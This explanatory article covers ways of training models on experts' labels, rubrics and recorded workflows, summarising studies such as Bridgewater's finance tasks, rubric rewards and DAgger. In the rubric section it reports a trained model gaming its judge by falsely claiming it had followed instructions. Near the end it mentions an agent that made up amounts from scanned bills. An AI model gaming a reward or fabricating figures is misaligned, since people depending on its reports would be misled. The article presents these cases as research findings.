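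Experts spend no extra time on logged decisions, which can be as reliable as labels made for training. *Automated abnormality classification of chest radiographs using deep convolutional neural networks* used a program to extract "normal" or "abnormal" from radiologists' routine reports. These labels matched the majority vote of three radiologists on 97% of 1,344 images, and manual checking against the reports raised this to 98%. Radiologists who labelled the images for the study needed 2.3 hours on average and agreed with one another on 95%. But the reports already covered this simple two-way decision, whereas a log of urgency decisions would leave out the specialists' telephone calls.

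### The Bridgewater study

Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (June 2026) describes a project that first used cheap labels and later expert ones. Staff at the hedge fund Bridgewater wrote it, and an article of the same title on Bridgewater's site gives the same account. They trained their model on Tinker, a service that Thinking Machines sells. The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out that both companies have an interest in the result and that the figures come from their own evaluation.

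The model had to do six tasks that the fund's investors do every day:

- decide whether a news article is relevant to a senior investment professional
- decide whether a central bank document signals the direction of interest rates
- decide whether a research document helps to answer an investor's question
- decide whether a research document is all recurring boilerplate or also has new analysis, and find the last page of the new material
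- find where the boilerplate begins in a document
- find where the boilerplate begins in an email

Investors can easily judge whether an article is relevant but struggle to explain why. They considered an article on President Trump's claim to Greenland irrelevant and one on his threat of new tariffs on China relevant, though both combine geopolitics and finance.

The researchers first tried prompting. Versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini averaged about 50% accuracy across the six tasks with a prompt that only stated the task. Investors then wrote fuller instructions and reframed some tasks. For news, they replaced the choice between relevant and irrelevant with three categories, including one for articles that are relevant but uninteresting, such as a report on a small company's stock market listing. Accuracy rose to the mid-70s, and automatic methods for improving prompts did not raise it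 further. The best model reached 78.2%, just below the 80% that investors expected of a system they could trust.

Bridgewater bought training labels from vendors whose staff weren't investment experts. Models trained on these labels did poorly, and when the researchers read the models' reasoning, they found that many of the labels were wrong. Having investors check every label would have cost too much, so the researchers trained a model on the vendors' labels, ran it on the same documents, and sent investors only those where the model's answer differed from the label. If a model can't reproduce a label from its own training set, the case is probably hard or the label is wrong.

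This method fails if the model has memorised its training set, because its predictions would then match every label. The method also finds only labels that conflict with the general pattern. If the vendors' staff had marked every small stock market listing as interesting, the model would have learned to do the same, and no investor would have seen those articles. Sending investors a random sample of the documents where the model's prediction matched the label would reveal such errors.

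The researchers used the corrected labels to train Qwen3-235B, an open model that initially scored 44.8%. A standard form of reinforcement learning raised its score to 73.5%, still below the best prompted model. Three changes to the training raised it to 84.7%: alternating between tasks from one batch to the next, using a different formula to limit the size of updates, and penalizing the model for drifting from its best earlier version. Removing any one of these changes lowered the score to between 72% and 75%.

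The final model made 29.8% fewer errors than the best prompted model and cost 13.8 times less to run per task, not counting the cost of the investors' time and the training. The companies don't report how many documents they used, how many labels the investors changed, or how accurate a model trained on the vendors' labels alone was. The study therefore supports the claim that a fine-tuned model can beat a prompted one on a firm's own judgments, but we can't tell from it how much of the improvement came from the experts' corrections. The newest GPT model mentioned in the study is GPT 5.4, and later models might do better with the same prompts.

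### Choosing cases for experts

Bridgewater's method needs a label to dispute. If no labels exist yet, the simplest alternative is uncertainty sampling, in which experts label the cases where the model is least certain. At the hospital, these are the letters to which the model gives a probability of urgency near 0.5. Labeling a letter at 0.98 would probably improve the model little. However, uncertainty sampling misses cases where the model is confident but wrong. If the model relies on the courtesy phrase, for example, it may give an urgent letter without the phrase a probability of 0.03, and no specialist will see that letter.

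*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes a related method that Google developed to find advertisements that break its rules. A language model first labels a large set of advertisements, for example as clickbait or harmless. A program then groups similar advertisements and finds pairs that are nearly alike but have different labels. Experts label these pairs, and engineers use some of the experts' labels to fine-tune the model and the rest to test it. The engineers repeat the process until the model stops improving.

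Krause and Chang compared models trained on 250 to 450 expert labels with models trained on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers. For the larger of two small models, agreement with experts rose from a kappa of 0.36 to 0.56 on an easier task and from 0.23 to 0.38 on a harder one. The smaller model didn't improve on either. The two training sets differed in label quality and balance as well as in the choice of cases. The experts agreed with one another at about 0.8, while the crowd agreed with the experts at only 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one. Rule-breaking advertisements made up about 40% of the expert set and 5% of the crowd's. Better labels or better balance could account for much of the gain, and Krause and Chang say that the method reliably beats crowd labels only when experts agree at above 0.8.

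A third method asks several models about the same case and sends experts those on which the models disagree. It can reveal a confident error, provided that the other models don't share it. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, used it to improve a codebook, a set of written rules for assigning labels. Two experienced mathematics teachers with doctorates had drawn up 29 labels for what tutors do in lessons, such as types of explanation or prompting, and had spent six months refining the rules. The researchers went back to the first version and had six models from different companies apply it to 6,595 remarks by tutors. They scored disagreement on each remark *u* as

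$$D(u) = \frac{-\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c}{\log_2 n}$$

where *p*<sub>c</sub> is the share of models that chose label *c* and *n* is the number of models. With six models, the score is 0 if all agree, 0.25 if one dissents, 0.39 if they split three against three, and 1 if each gives a different label.

The two experts then gave input on the disputed remarks in three ways, and a language model wrote it into the codebook. In the first, they edited changes that the model had proposed. In the second, they answered the model's questions about where one label ends and another begins. In the third, they each labelled 60 disputed remarks and gave their reasons, without seeing the models' choices. The six models then applied each codebook to 4,032 other remarks that the experts had labelled.

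| Codebook | Time per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First version | – | 53.4% |
| Revised by a model alone | None | 53.1% |
| Experts edited proposed changes | 53 minutes | 52.0–53.7% |
| Experts answered questions | 179 minutes | 55.2–60.5% |
| Experts labelled disputed remarks and gave reasons | 169 minutes | 64.9% |
| Experts' own final version | About 300 hours, including all labelling | 57.8% |

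Editing the model's proposals barely helped. Labelling remarks and giving reasons worked best, especially for the labels the models had disagreed on most, where the F1 score rose from 0.30 to 0.57. The models received the codebook in their prompts and were not retrained, but the 120 labelled remarks could also serve as training examples.

The study doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing disputed cases, because the experts never labelled a random set for comparison. They also did the three exercises in the same order, with labelling last, so practice may have improved the labelling. They had already spent six months on these labels before they began, so experts who are new to a set of categories would probably need more than the three hours these experts took to reach the same result.

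## Using experts' stated reasons and criteria in training

The mathematics teachers' reasons improved a prompt. An organisation can also use such reasons to train a model by turning them into a rubric, which is a written list of criteria with points for each. The model's score on the rubric is then its reward in reinforcement learning.

### From criteria to a reward

Suppose the invented hospital wants its model to draft the reply to the general practitioner who wrote about the seventy-year-old woman. A specialist lists what a good reply does and how much each item matters:

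- it tells the practice whether to start steroids now (1.0 point)
- it says when the clinic will see her (0.7 points)
- it asks for any recent blood results (0.3 points)

The model drafts four replies. A second language model, called the judge, reads each reply and marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0). The reward for a reply *ŷ* to case *x* is the share of the points it earns, where *w*<sub>j</sub> is the number of points for criterion *j* and *c*<sub>j</sub> is the judge's mark:

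$$r(x,\hat y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,\hat y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

| Reply | Steroids (1.0) | Appointment (0.7) | Blood results (0.3) | Reward | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | +0.25 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.85 | +0.10 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.65 | −0.10 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.25 |

GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, compares each reply's score with the group average, here 0.75. Training makes A and B more likely and C and D less likely, with the largest changes for A and D.

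Partial credit helps avoid the problem in Verma's stalled run, where every attempt earned the same reward. Suppose only a perfect reply earned a reward, and the model wrote one 10% of the time. With eight drafts per letter, the chance that all fail or all succeed is 0.9⁸ + 0.1⁸, or 43%, so the model would learn nothing from almost half of the letters.

Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, describe how they turned experts' reasons into a reward. The researchers, who work at the investment company Vanguard, trained a model to rewrite questions into better search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites 0, 1 or 2 and explained why. The researchers condensed the explanations into four weighted criteria, such as whether the rewrite kept the meaning of the question. Before training, they compared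 a judge's scores on these criteria with the experts' grades. The final reward combined the rubric with an automatic measure of whether the search found the answer. It distinguished between rewrites in 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% for a simple hit-or-miss reward, and search results improved by up to 6%. Because the researchers introduced finer grading and the experts' criteria together, it is unknown how much of that gain came from the criteria.

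A weighted sum also lets minor strengths make up for a serious omission. Reply D leaves out the steroids, so the patient could lose her sight, but it still gets half the points. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) uses a different formula. Each hard rule counts for a full point, and all the graded qualities together count for less than one. If the instruction about steroids were the only hard rule, D could score at most 0.99, and any reply that included the instruction would score at least 1.

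### Training on rubrics

Much of the 2026 work builds on *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), in which Gunjal, Wang and colleagues had a language model write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical questions. They then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with these rubrics as the reward. They tested it on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. It scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model whose reward was a judge's mark out of ten. Using the same generic criteria for every question worked less well than using a rubric for each. The best results came from showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single mark, although scoring each criterion separately and taking a weighted sum makes it easier to see why a reply scored badly.

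A further experiment, in which the researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others, shows how much the source of the rubric matters.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on experts' answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's mark, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model's rubric, from the question alone | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
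| Model's rubric, from the question and a reference answer | 35.9% |

A model that saw a good answer wrote rubrics about as useful as the physicians' own. An organisation that already has its experts' answers may therefore not also need to ask them for criteria. The large gap between fine-tuning and the rubric methods probably overstates the advantage of rubrics, because the test also scores answers with physicians' rubrics.

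### How closely generated rubrics match experts' rubrics

Rubrics with different criteria can train equally good models. Liu and Wang trained a model to write rubrics from a request alone and compared its rubrics with experts' rubrics for the same requests. The model's rubrics included 31.1% of the experts' criteria for 419 chat requests and 47.2% for 123 requests with detailed instructions.

They then trained the rubric writer further, rewarding it whenever its rubric ranked a preferred answer above a rejected one. The matches fell to 27.4% and 39.2%, but the rubrics picked the preferred answer about as often as before. General qualities such as accuracy had replaced explicit requirements such as writing entirely in Spanish. An organisation that tests a rubric only by whether it picks the better answer could lose its experts' criteria without noticing.

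Generated criteria can also cover the right topic but lack the correct answer. In finance, "states the company's debt ratio" is of little use to a judge that doesn't know the ratio. In *FinAutoRubric*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) had experts write general guidance once. For each new question, one AI agent then researched the expected figures and another checked them. On three sets of finance questions, these rubrics matched 60.8%, 40.7% and 80.8% of the experts' criteria, including the expected values, compared with 32.5%, 32.9% and 46.4% for rubrics from a single request to a model. When only the topic had to match, even the simpler methods matched between 47% and 95% of the experts' criteria.

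A mismatch isn't always the model's mistake. Three analysts compared the two kinds of rubric for 45 of the questions without knowing which was which, and each preferred the generated ones overall. But the analysts work in-house for the project, and Lee and colleagues didn't use the rubrics to train a model.

### Criteria that a judge can't mark reliably

During training, a model can learn to get high scores from the judge without meeting the criteria. Liu and Wang found this in a model they trained with an earlier rubric system as the reward. After training, the model ended 56 of its 541 test answers by claiming it had followed the instructions, up from one before training. The share of requests on which it followed every instruction fell from 72.1% to 63.4%.

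A program can check some criteria instead. One request asked for at least 15 uses of the letter "p", and the two answers had 16 and 13. The earlier system's judge, which could only read the answers, chose the one with 13 every time. Liu and Wang's judge counted the letters with a short program and chose correctly.

A program can't check whether a reply is courteous, and a judge may say yes on one reading and no on the next. In *RAR²*, Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026) have the judge mark each answer several times to find criteria it applies inconsistently. If the judge finds reply A courteous in three of five readings and reply B in two, the difference could easily be noise. If it finds the steroid instruction in A all five times and in D never, the difference is real.

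Their method estimates φ, the correlation between repeated marks of the same answer. With *K* marks per answer, the share of the variation in average marks that reflects real differences between answers is

$$\rho=\frac{K\varphi}{1+(K-1)\varphi}$$

With five marks, ρ is 0.36 if φ is 0.1 and 0.83 if φ is 0.5. The method includes a criterion in the reward only if the probability that ρ is at least 0.5 is high enough.

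On HealthBench, more than 40% of the criteria's training signals were unstable. Dropping unreliable criteria raised the average score on five test sets by 3.09 points for a small model and 3.66 for a larger one, compared with keeping every criterion and averaging the same number of marks. The extra judging added less than 3% to training time because it can run in parallel.

A consistent judge can still be wrong. When the researchers removed the randomness from the judge's output, its marks became more consistent, but its agreement with experts fell by more than 15%. The filter may also remove criteria that matter to specialists but are hard to define, such as tact. Yin and colleagues let an organisation choose criteria that the filter must keep, though the judge's marks on them will stay inconsistent.

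### Learning criteria from comments

Experts who have never written a rubric often leave comments on other people's drafts. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026) had a language model infer a rubric from such comments. The model then used the rubric to predict what the expert would write about a given passage, and recorded which criteria it had relied on. A judge compared the prediction with the actual comment, and the model revised the rubric where the two differed, repeating this process for ten rounds.

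The first rubric for one reviewer's comments on research proposals had five criteria, including missing citations and overly broad research questions. The revised rubric had nine, with additions including literature reviews that list papers without comparing them. It also covered what the reviewer praised, such as well-formulated limitations.

On new drafts from nine tasks, the judge gave the predicted comments an average of 2.90 out of 10 without a rubric, 4.66 with the first rubric and 4.93 with the revised one. Most of the gain came from the seven tasks where a language model had written the comments from an existing rubric, which probably made the criteria easier to recover. In the other two tasks, which had naturally occurring comments, the revised rubric raised the score from 3.00 to 3.42 for research proposals and from 7.98 to 8.71 for essays. The score for proposals without a rubric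 varied by about half a point between runs, so only the gain on essays is clear.

Specialists also tend to comment where a draft falls short. If every draft at the hospital already mentions the appointment, no specialist will comment on it, and the learned rubric will leave it out. A model trained on that rubric could stop mentioning the appointment without losing reward. Showing the finished rubric to a specialist and asking what is missing would catch some of these gaps.

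### Whether stated criteria carry expertise

The case for training on stated criteria rests on three premises:

1. Experts know which criteria they use.
2. They can put those criteria into words.
3. They decide cases by the criteria they state.

If all three are true, a model that follows the stated criteria will decide as the experts do. The main objection is that much expertise is tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to state it fully. An expert may also sincerely state one rule but apply another.

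In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested how much experts' statements help a model match their judgments. Nine experts, three from language-processing research and six from the IT industry, had scored business proposals on six qualities, including technical validity, market size and innovativeness. Each expert later filled in a questionnaire about their background, their criteria for each quality, and their reasons for some of their scores. The researchers then tried to make Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights, reproduce each expert's scores.

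They added the experts' statements through model editing, which makes targeted changes to a model's weights to insert a few pieces of knowledge and is mostly used to correct facts. The table gives the share of scores that the model reproduced exactly, averaged over the nine experts.

| Method | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Prompt with a description of the task | 16.1% |
| Prompt with examples of the expert's scores | 27.1% |
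| Fine-tuning on the expert's scores | 33.3% |
| Editing with the expert's background | 29.4% |
| Editing with background and criteria | 26.3% |
| Editing with background, criteria and reasons | 24.3% |

Adding the criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, by between 0.8 and 13.3 points. It made no difference for one and raised accuracy by 2.0 points for the other. If the criteria were irrelevant, at least seven of the eight changes would still go in the same direction about 7% of the time. The result suggests that adding the criteria lowers accuracy, but nine experts are too few to be sure.

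It's also unclear which premise failed, if any did. The experts described their criteria after scoring the proposals, so they may have been justifying their scores rather than recalling how they reached them. Their standards may also have changed in between, as standards can even during grading. When experts rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were the same, and the rest had changed by one point. These percentages could come from as few as eight scores, so they are only a rough guide.

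The method may be at fault instead. Lin and colleagues used one editing technique on one small model, and a technique for inserting facts may handle a scoring rule badly even when the rule is accurate. They didn't try putting the criteria in a prompt. The model may also have lacked necessary information. After editing, it matched about a third of the scores for technical validity, market size and specificity, but fewer than a tenth for innovativeness, competitive advantage and whether customers need the product. An expert has to know what already exists to judge innovativeness, and a statement of criteria doesn't supply that knowledge.

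*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) provides stronger evidence for tacit knowledge. Models read short summaries of management research ideas and predicted which of four tiers of journal had published the work. Eleven leading models, with a rubric based on experts' criteria in the prompt, averaged 31.1% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. A small model fine-tuned on past publications reached 59.2%, so the publication record held patterns that the rubric didn't convey. But the model learned where journals publish work, which isn't quite the same as learning what experts think. Individual experts may not know the patterns it learned, since the majority vote of a panel of journal editors and board members was right only 41.6% of the time.

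Other evidence favours stated criteria. The Bridgewater investors' written instructions greatly improved the leading models' accuracy on financial documents. For *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) interviewed experts about specific AI answers to news questions and turned their reasoning into written standards for judging the sources such answers cite. Two experts who hadn't helped write the standards applied them to new sources. They agreed on the type of source at a level of 0.83 on a measure similar to kappa, so people can at least pass these criteria on to one another.

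A judge model that was built on the written standards had a kappa of 0.79 with the experts on which sources were bad. Two AI agents that wrote their own rubrics from a short description of the task reached 0.03 and 0.30. However, the researchers had also tuned the first judge against experts' labels, which the two agents never saw, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the written standards.

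Several differences between the studies could explain why their results differ. Bridgewater's models started with a prompt that only named the task, so the investors' instructions could add a lot. The model in Lin's study already had a description of each quality and examples of the expert's scores. In *FinCoT*, Nitarach, Sirichotedumrong and colleagues (2025) similarly found that putting financial experts' reasoning plans into prompts helped most with models that had no extra training in finance.

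The experts also produced their criteria differently. Bridgewater's investors wrote instructions and redesigned some of the tasks, and Goldfarb and colleagues revised their standards against examples until other experts could apply them consistently, whereas the experts in Lin's study answered a questionnaire once. Bridgewater's models were also far larger and read the criteria in a prompt, which is how such models normally receive instructions. A firm's shared standard is probably easier to write down than one person's scoring habits.

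No study has yet separated these explanations. Researchers could do so by asking Lin's nine experts for their criteria before they score new proposals, then giving those criteria to a current large model in its prompt. If accuracy rose for most of the experts, the editing method, the small model or the late questionnaire probably caused the earlier losses. If accuracy still fell, the experts probably don't score by the criteria they state. Researchers could check this without a model by giving one expert's criteria to a colleague and asking the colleague to reproduce the expert's scores.

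## Training a model on the steps experts take

Even if experts can't fully state their criteria, an organisation can record what they do. A workflow is an ordered record of how an expert handled one case: what the expert looked at, did, checked and handed over. For the seventy-year-old woman with the new headache, the specialist's workflow might be:

1. read the letter
2. look up her blood tests
3. ring the practice to ask whether she has started steroids
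4. mark the letter urgent
5. ask the booking clerk for an appointment this week

The hospital has so far stored only the fourth step. A model trained on whole workflows could learn to make a phone call before deciding, an action that never appears as a label.

### Capturing a workflow

One way to capture a workflow is to record the screen. Wang and colleagues recorded every mouse and keyboard action of their 48 professionals and took a screenshot at each one. The average task took 5,831 raw actions, or 981 once the researchers merged runs of key presses and scrolling. A program then cut each recording where the screen changed sharply. A language model joined related fragments into steps and named each one, for example "apply formatting to data sheet".

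Recordings leave out whatever doesn't show on the screen. In *LegacyWorld*, Reintjes, Chand and colleagues (2026) gave six AI agents 28 tasks in Windows programs, including dental and clinical record systems. The agents worked either from instructions that experts had helped to write or from instructions that a model had derived from a video of an expert doing the task once. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 22 of the 28 tasks correctly with the experts' instructions and 14 with those derived from video. Three other agents' success rates were 18 to 25 percentage points lower with the video-derived instructions, and the remaining two agents completed almost no tasks with either set. The videos highlighted mouse clicks but had no log of key presses, so they could miss keyboard shortcuts, off-screen typing and the expert's unspoken assumptions. Each agent tried each task only once per set of instructions,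 and nobody retrained the agents, so the results don't measure the effect of training on the captured procedures.

Software logs are cheaper than video and show exactly which records an expert opened and when, but they don't cover telephone calls. Neither logs nor video show what the expert was deciding, so researchers ask the experts. In a think-aloud session, experts describe what they are doing while they do it. In cognitive task analysis, an interviewer takes the expert back through a task, often with a recording, and asks what the expert noticed at each point and what the alternatives were.

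Experts leave out much of what they do when they describe their own work. Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three surgeons teaching a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. The surgeons thought aloud and were told to be as thorough as possible. The researchers then interviewed them, drew up a checklist of 26 essential steps and a list of decisions, and checked how many of these each surgeon had mentioned while teaching.

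| Surgeon | Steps mentioned | Steps with an explanation of how to do them | Decisions mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

All three surgeons were known in their department as outstanding teachers. Sullivan and colleagues attribute the gaps to automation, meaning that with practice experts come to perform a skill without conscious attention and can no longer consciously recall its steps. The checklist came from the same three surgeons, so it omits any step that all three also forgot in the interviews.

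*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports a similar study of cricothyrotomy, an emergency opening of the airway through the neck, and drew on three further surgeons for its list of steps. While teaching, experts left out an average of 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. In interviews, they described 44% of all the steps unprompted and 66% with structured questions. Even a structured interview with one expert therefore misses about a third of the steps, so an organisation needs to interview several experts. *Task analysis method for procedural training curriculum development* lists 29 steps and 39 decisions for placing a tube in a large vein. Most of the decisions came from a survey of 13 people after the first interview.

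Sullivan and colleagues estimate that an hour of expertise takes 30 to 35 hours to analyse in this way. A hospital could do that for a few common kinds of referral but not for every letter. If the work is recorded, omitted decisions do more harm than omitted actions because the recording shows only the actions, so interview time is best spent on decisions.

*KUPAS MASTER* (2026), a technical report on a commercial product for collecting expertise, describes a format for the product's records. The format separates actions the expert planned, attempted and completed, and keeps practitioners' own reasons apart from explanations a model wrote. It also keeps failed attempts when a later action solved the problem. People tidying a record tend to delete these attempts, but they may be the only examples of how an expert recovers from a mistake.

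### Why errors compound

The simplest way to train on workflows is to fine-tune a model to imitate them one step at a time. The case *x* is now everything that has happened so far, and the label *y* is the expert's next action.

A mistake in sorting letters affects only one letter, but in a workflow each action changes what the model sees next. Suppose the model opens the record of another patient with the same surname. Specialists rarely do this, so the recordings contain almost no examples of what to do afterwards, and the model carries on with the wrong blood results.

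Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors compound when a model imitates experts. If the chance of a mistake at one step is ε and the task has *T* steps, the expected number of mistakes is at most on the order of ε*T*² for plain imitation. If experts also label the situations that the model reaches, this bound falls to the order of ε*T*.

| Training | Bound | ε = 0.01, *T* = 20 | ε = 0.01, *T* = 40 |
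|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings of experts only | ε*T*² | 4 | 16 |
| Expert labels on situations the model reaches | ε*T* | 0.2 | 0.4 |

These are upper bounds, so a model may do much better, depending on how easily it recovers from mistakes. Suppose that after its first mistake the model gets every later step wrong. A mistake at the first step then makes all 20 steps wrong, while a first mistake at the last step makes only one wrong. The average over all cases, including the 82% in which the model makes no mistake, is about 2 wrong steps per case, half the bound. If the model instead recovers immediately after each mistake, plain imitation also averages only 0.2 wrong steps per case.

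The two bounds also define ε differently. For plain imitation, it is the error rate in situations that experts reach, while for the smaller bound it is the error rate in situations that the model reaches, where 1% may be much harder to achieve. Labels don't help after a mistake that nobody can undo.

### DAgger

The standard remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). It works in rounds:

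1. Train a model on recordings of experts.
2. Let the model and an expert work through new cases together. At each step, the expert acts with probability β and the model with probability 1 − β.
3. At every step, record what the expert would do, even when the model acts.
4. Add these labels to all the earlier ones and train the model again on the whole set.
5. Lower β and go back to step 2.

If *D*<sub>i</sub> is the training set in round *i*, *s* a situation reached in that round and *a*<sub>e</sub> the expert's action there, the fourth step is

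$$D_{i+1} = D_i \cup \{(s, a_e)\}$$

for all the situations in the round. When the model opens the wrong patient's record, the specialist sees it on the screen and records "close this and search by date of birth". The next version of the model trains on that example. As β falls, the model acts more often, and the training set fills with the situations it gets itself into.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell tested DAgger on a racing game, where it learned from a person's steering, and on Super Mario Bros., where it learned from a planning program. It outperformed earlier methods on both. In office work, a hundred cases of 20 steps would need 2,000 expert labels per round, which would take about five and a half hours at ten seconds each. The hospital would also have to run the model in a copy of its systems, because the method depends on letting the model make mistakes.

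Recent work with language models avoids this burden by using a stronger model as the expert. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to fix software bugs, with a larger model as the teacher. The table shows how many of 466 real bugs from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark each version fixed.

| Training | 4 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
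|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Imitation of the teacher's successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| Model acts alone, teacher's probabilities guide every token | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Model starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Li and colleagues also measured how far the smaller model's choices differed from the teacher's in situations the smaller model had reached on its own. With plain imitation, the difference fell to 0.10 and then rose to 0.126 as training went on, while with DAgger it stayed near 0.10. This supports the theory more directly than the success rates do, because it shows imitation getting worse in situations where the expert had given no examples. But the models were small, the gain over imitation was four to six points, and no person supplied any of the steps.

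*Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) argues that DAgger suits robots better than language-model agents. DAgger treats every label as correct, but a teacher model makes mistakes, and a single step of a long task is hard to judge by itself. The paper's method looks for the first wrong step in the model's own attempt, corrects it, and lets the model continue from there. Further training rewards the model over short stretches of the task.

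Supervising individual steps could also save experts' time. If a model has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each of 20 steps, about 18 of 100 attempts will contain at least one. A specialist could correct only the first mistake in each of those attempts, writing about 18 corrections instead of labeling all 2,000 steps, though somebody would still have to read the attempts to find the mistakes. These corrections would show the model how to avoid opening the wrong record, for example, but not what to do after opening it.

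### Which steps come from people

Developers often describe training data as expert demonstrations when a model produced part or all of it. Four recent projects divide the work differently.

| Project | From people | From a model |
|---|---|---|
| *Qwen-CUA* | Mouse and keyboard actions | The reasoning behind each action |
| *MedCaseReasoning* | Reasoning in published case reports | Extraction of the reasoning and its final wording |
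| FLAME | Input to 40 templates of reasoning | The reasoning in 3,000 training cases |
| *WorkFactory* | Some of the source files and finished documents behind the tasks | Every demonstration |

In *Qwen-CUA* (2026), the Qwen Team and Xlang Lab describe a model that operates a computer using screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. People were recorded carrying out long tasks in everyday and specialist software, including engineering design programs, and the recordings show them recovering from errors and checking the final result. They didn't explain each step, so another model wrote a reason for every action based on the screen and the action itself, and a filter removed reasons that conflicted with either. A plausible reason can pass this filter even if it wasn't the person's. For example, a specialist might call a medical practice because its letters are often incomplete, but a model that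 sees only the call might write that the specialist called because the letter doesn't mention steroids.

Qwen-CUA scored 86.2 on OSWorld-Verified, a test of everyday computer tasks, compared with 73.3 for the general model Qwen3.7. Its developers also used reinforcement learning on about 40,000 tasks with automatic checks, so the score doesn't show how much the human recordings contributed.

*MedCaseReasoning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses case reports, in which clinicians describe an unusual patient and explain how they reached the diagnosis. OpenAI's o4-mini split 14,489 reports into the patient's presentation, a list of the clinicians' reasons, and the diagnosis. Wu and colleagues then had the model they were going to train join the reasons into continuous prose, because a stronger model might have added information that wasn't in the reports. Four physicians checked 100 cases and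 judged 93% of the reasoning steps faithful to the report and clinically relevant.

Fine-tuning on 13,092 of these cases improved all three models tested. The table shows the share of test cases each model diagnosed correctly on its first attempt and the share of the clinicians' reasons that appeared in its reasoning.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Reasons before | Reasons after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
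| Llama 3.1 | 16.1% | 27.8% | 45.1% | 48.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 17.4% | 24.9% | 32.4% | 48.6% |
| MedReason | 24.8% | 30.3% | 40.7% | 52.2% |

Llama gained most in accuracy and least in agreement with the clinicians' reasons, so learning their reasoning probably doesn't account for the whole improvement. The models also saw thousands of new diagnoses in training, while the versions they were compared with had seen none of them. A case report is also a weaker record of an expert's steps than a recording. Its writer already knows the answer and is arguing for it, presents the patient at a single point in time, and may leave out tests and wrong turns along the way.

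The human contribution is hardest to determine in FLAME, the tool for programmes that divert offenders from prison. Chicago Booth Review's *Can a Machine-Learning Model Reason Like an Expert?* (2025) describes FLAME's 40 starting examples as a case manager's deductions. But *Latent Feature Mining for Predictive Model Enhancement with Large Language Models* (Li, Shi and Ward, 2024) reports that the researchers developed them from human input, an established formula for risk scores, and a code book that explains how the programme calculates risk. To produce the 3,000 training cases, the researchers gave a language model a client's details, the recorded risk score and one of the 40 examples. The model then wrote reasoning that led to that score.

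Chicago Booth reported an accuracy of about 75%, which measures agreement with the risk level in the programme's records, not with who later reoffended. FLAME's advantage over conventional models was greatest for clients at very high risk, where the best FLAME model had an F1 score of 0.81 and no conventional model exceeded 0.20. But the templates drew on the rules for calculating risk, which the conventional models had to infer from data, so some of FLAME's advantage may come from the code book and not from a case manager's way of thinking. The choice of model also mattered, as Llama 2 scored only 0.38 for the same clients.

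In *WorkFactory*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a teacher model carry out 112,686 tasks they constructed from 612 occupations, with no human demonstrations. On the same tasks, the stronger of two teachers raised the trained model's rating by 235 Elo points, enough to win about 79% of head-to-head comparisons. The trained models also picked up their teacher's way of working. This approach is cheap and covers a wide range of work, but it passes on the teacher model's practice. An organisation that wants a model to learn its own experts' practice would have to get it from them.

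### How agents' steps differ from people's

Wang and colleagues found an 83% match on broad steps between agents and professionals, about as close as the 84% match between professionals who worked without AI. At the next level of detail, agents matched only 34.9% of the steps of people who wrote programs for the task and 7.1% of the steps of people who didn't. The agents wrote programs for almost everything, even logos and slides, whereas most people worked by hand in applications such as Excel and PowerPoint.

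These agents used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models complete more tasks. The steps an agent takes also depend on the tools its developers give it. Qwen-CUA normally has only a mouse and keyboard, so it has to work through the same windows as a person. When its developers also let it type commands directly to the computer, it needed far fewer steps.

Human workflows helped Wang's agents with some tasks and not others. The agent that had made up amounts for a set of scanned bills succeeded once its prompt included a person's workflow, which was to look at the bills one by one, note the amounts, then build the table. On a data analysis task, another agent got stuck looking for the right files, and a workflow didn't help, apparently because the agent knew what to do but couldn't do it. When a person found the files for it, the agent finished correctly, and the work took 68.7% less time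 than a person needed alone. These single demonstrations show that such help can work, but not how often it does.

### Whether matching steps is worthwhile

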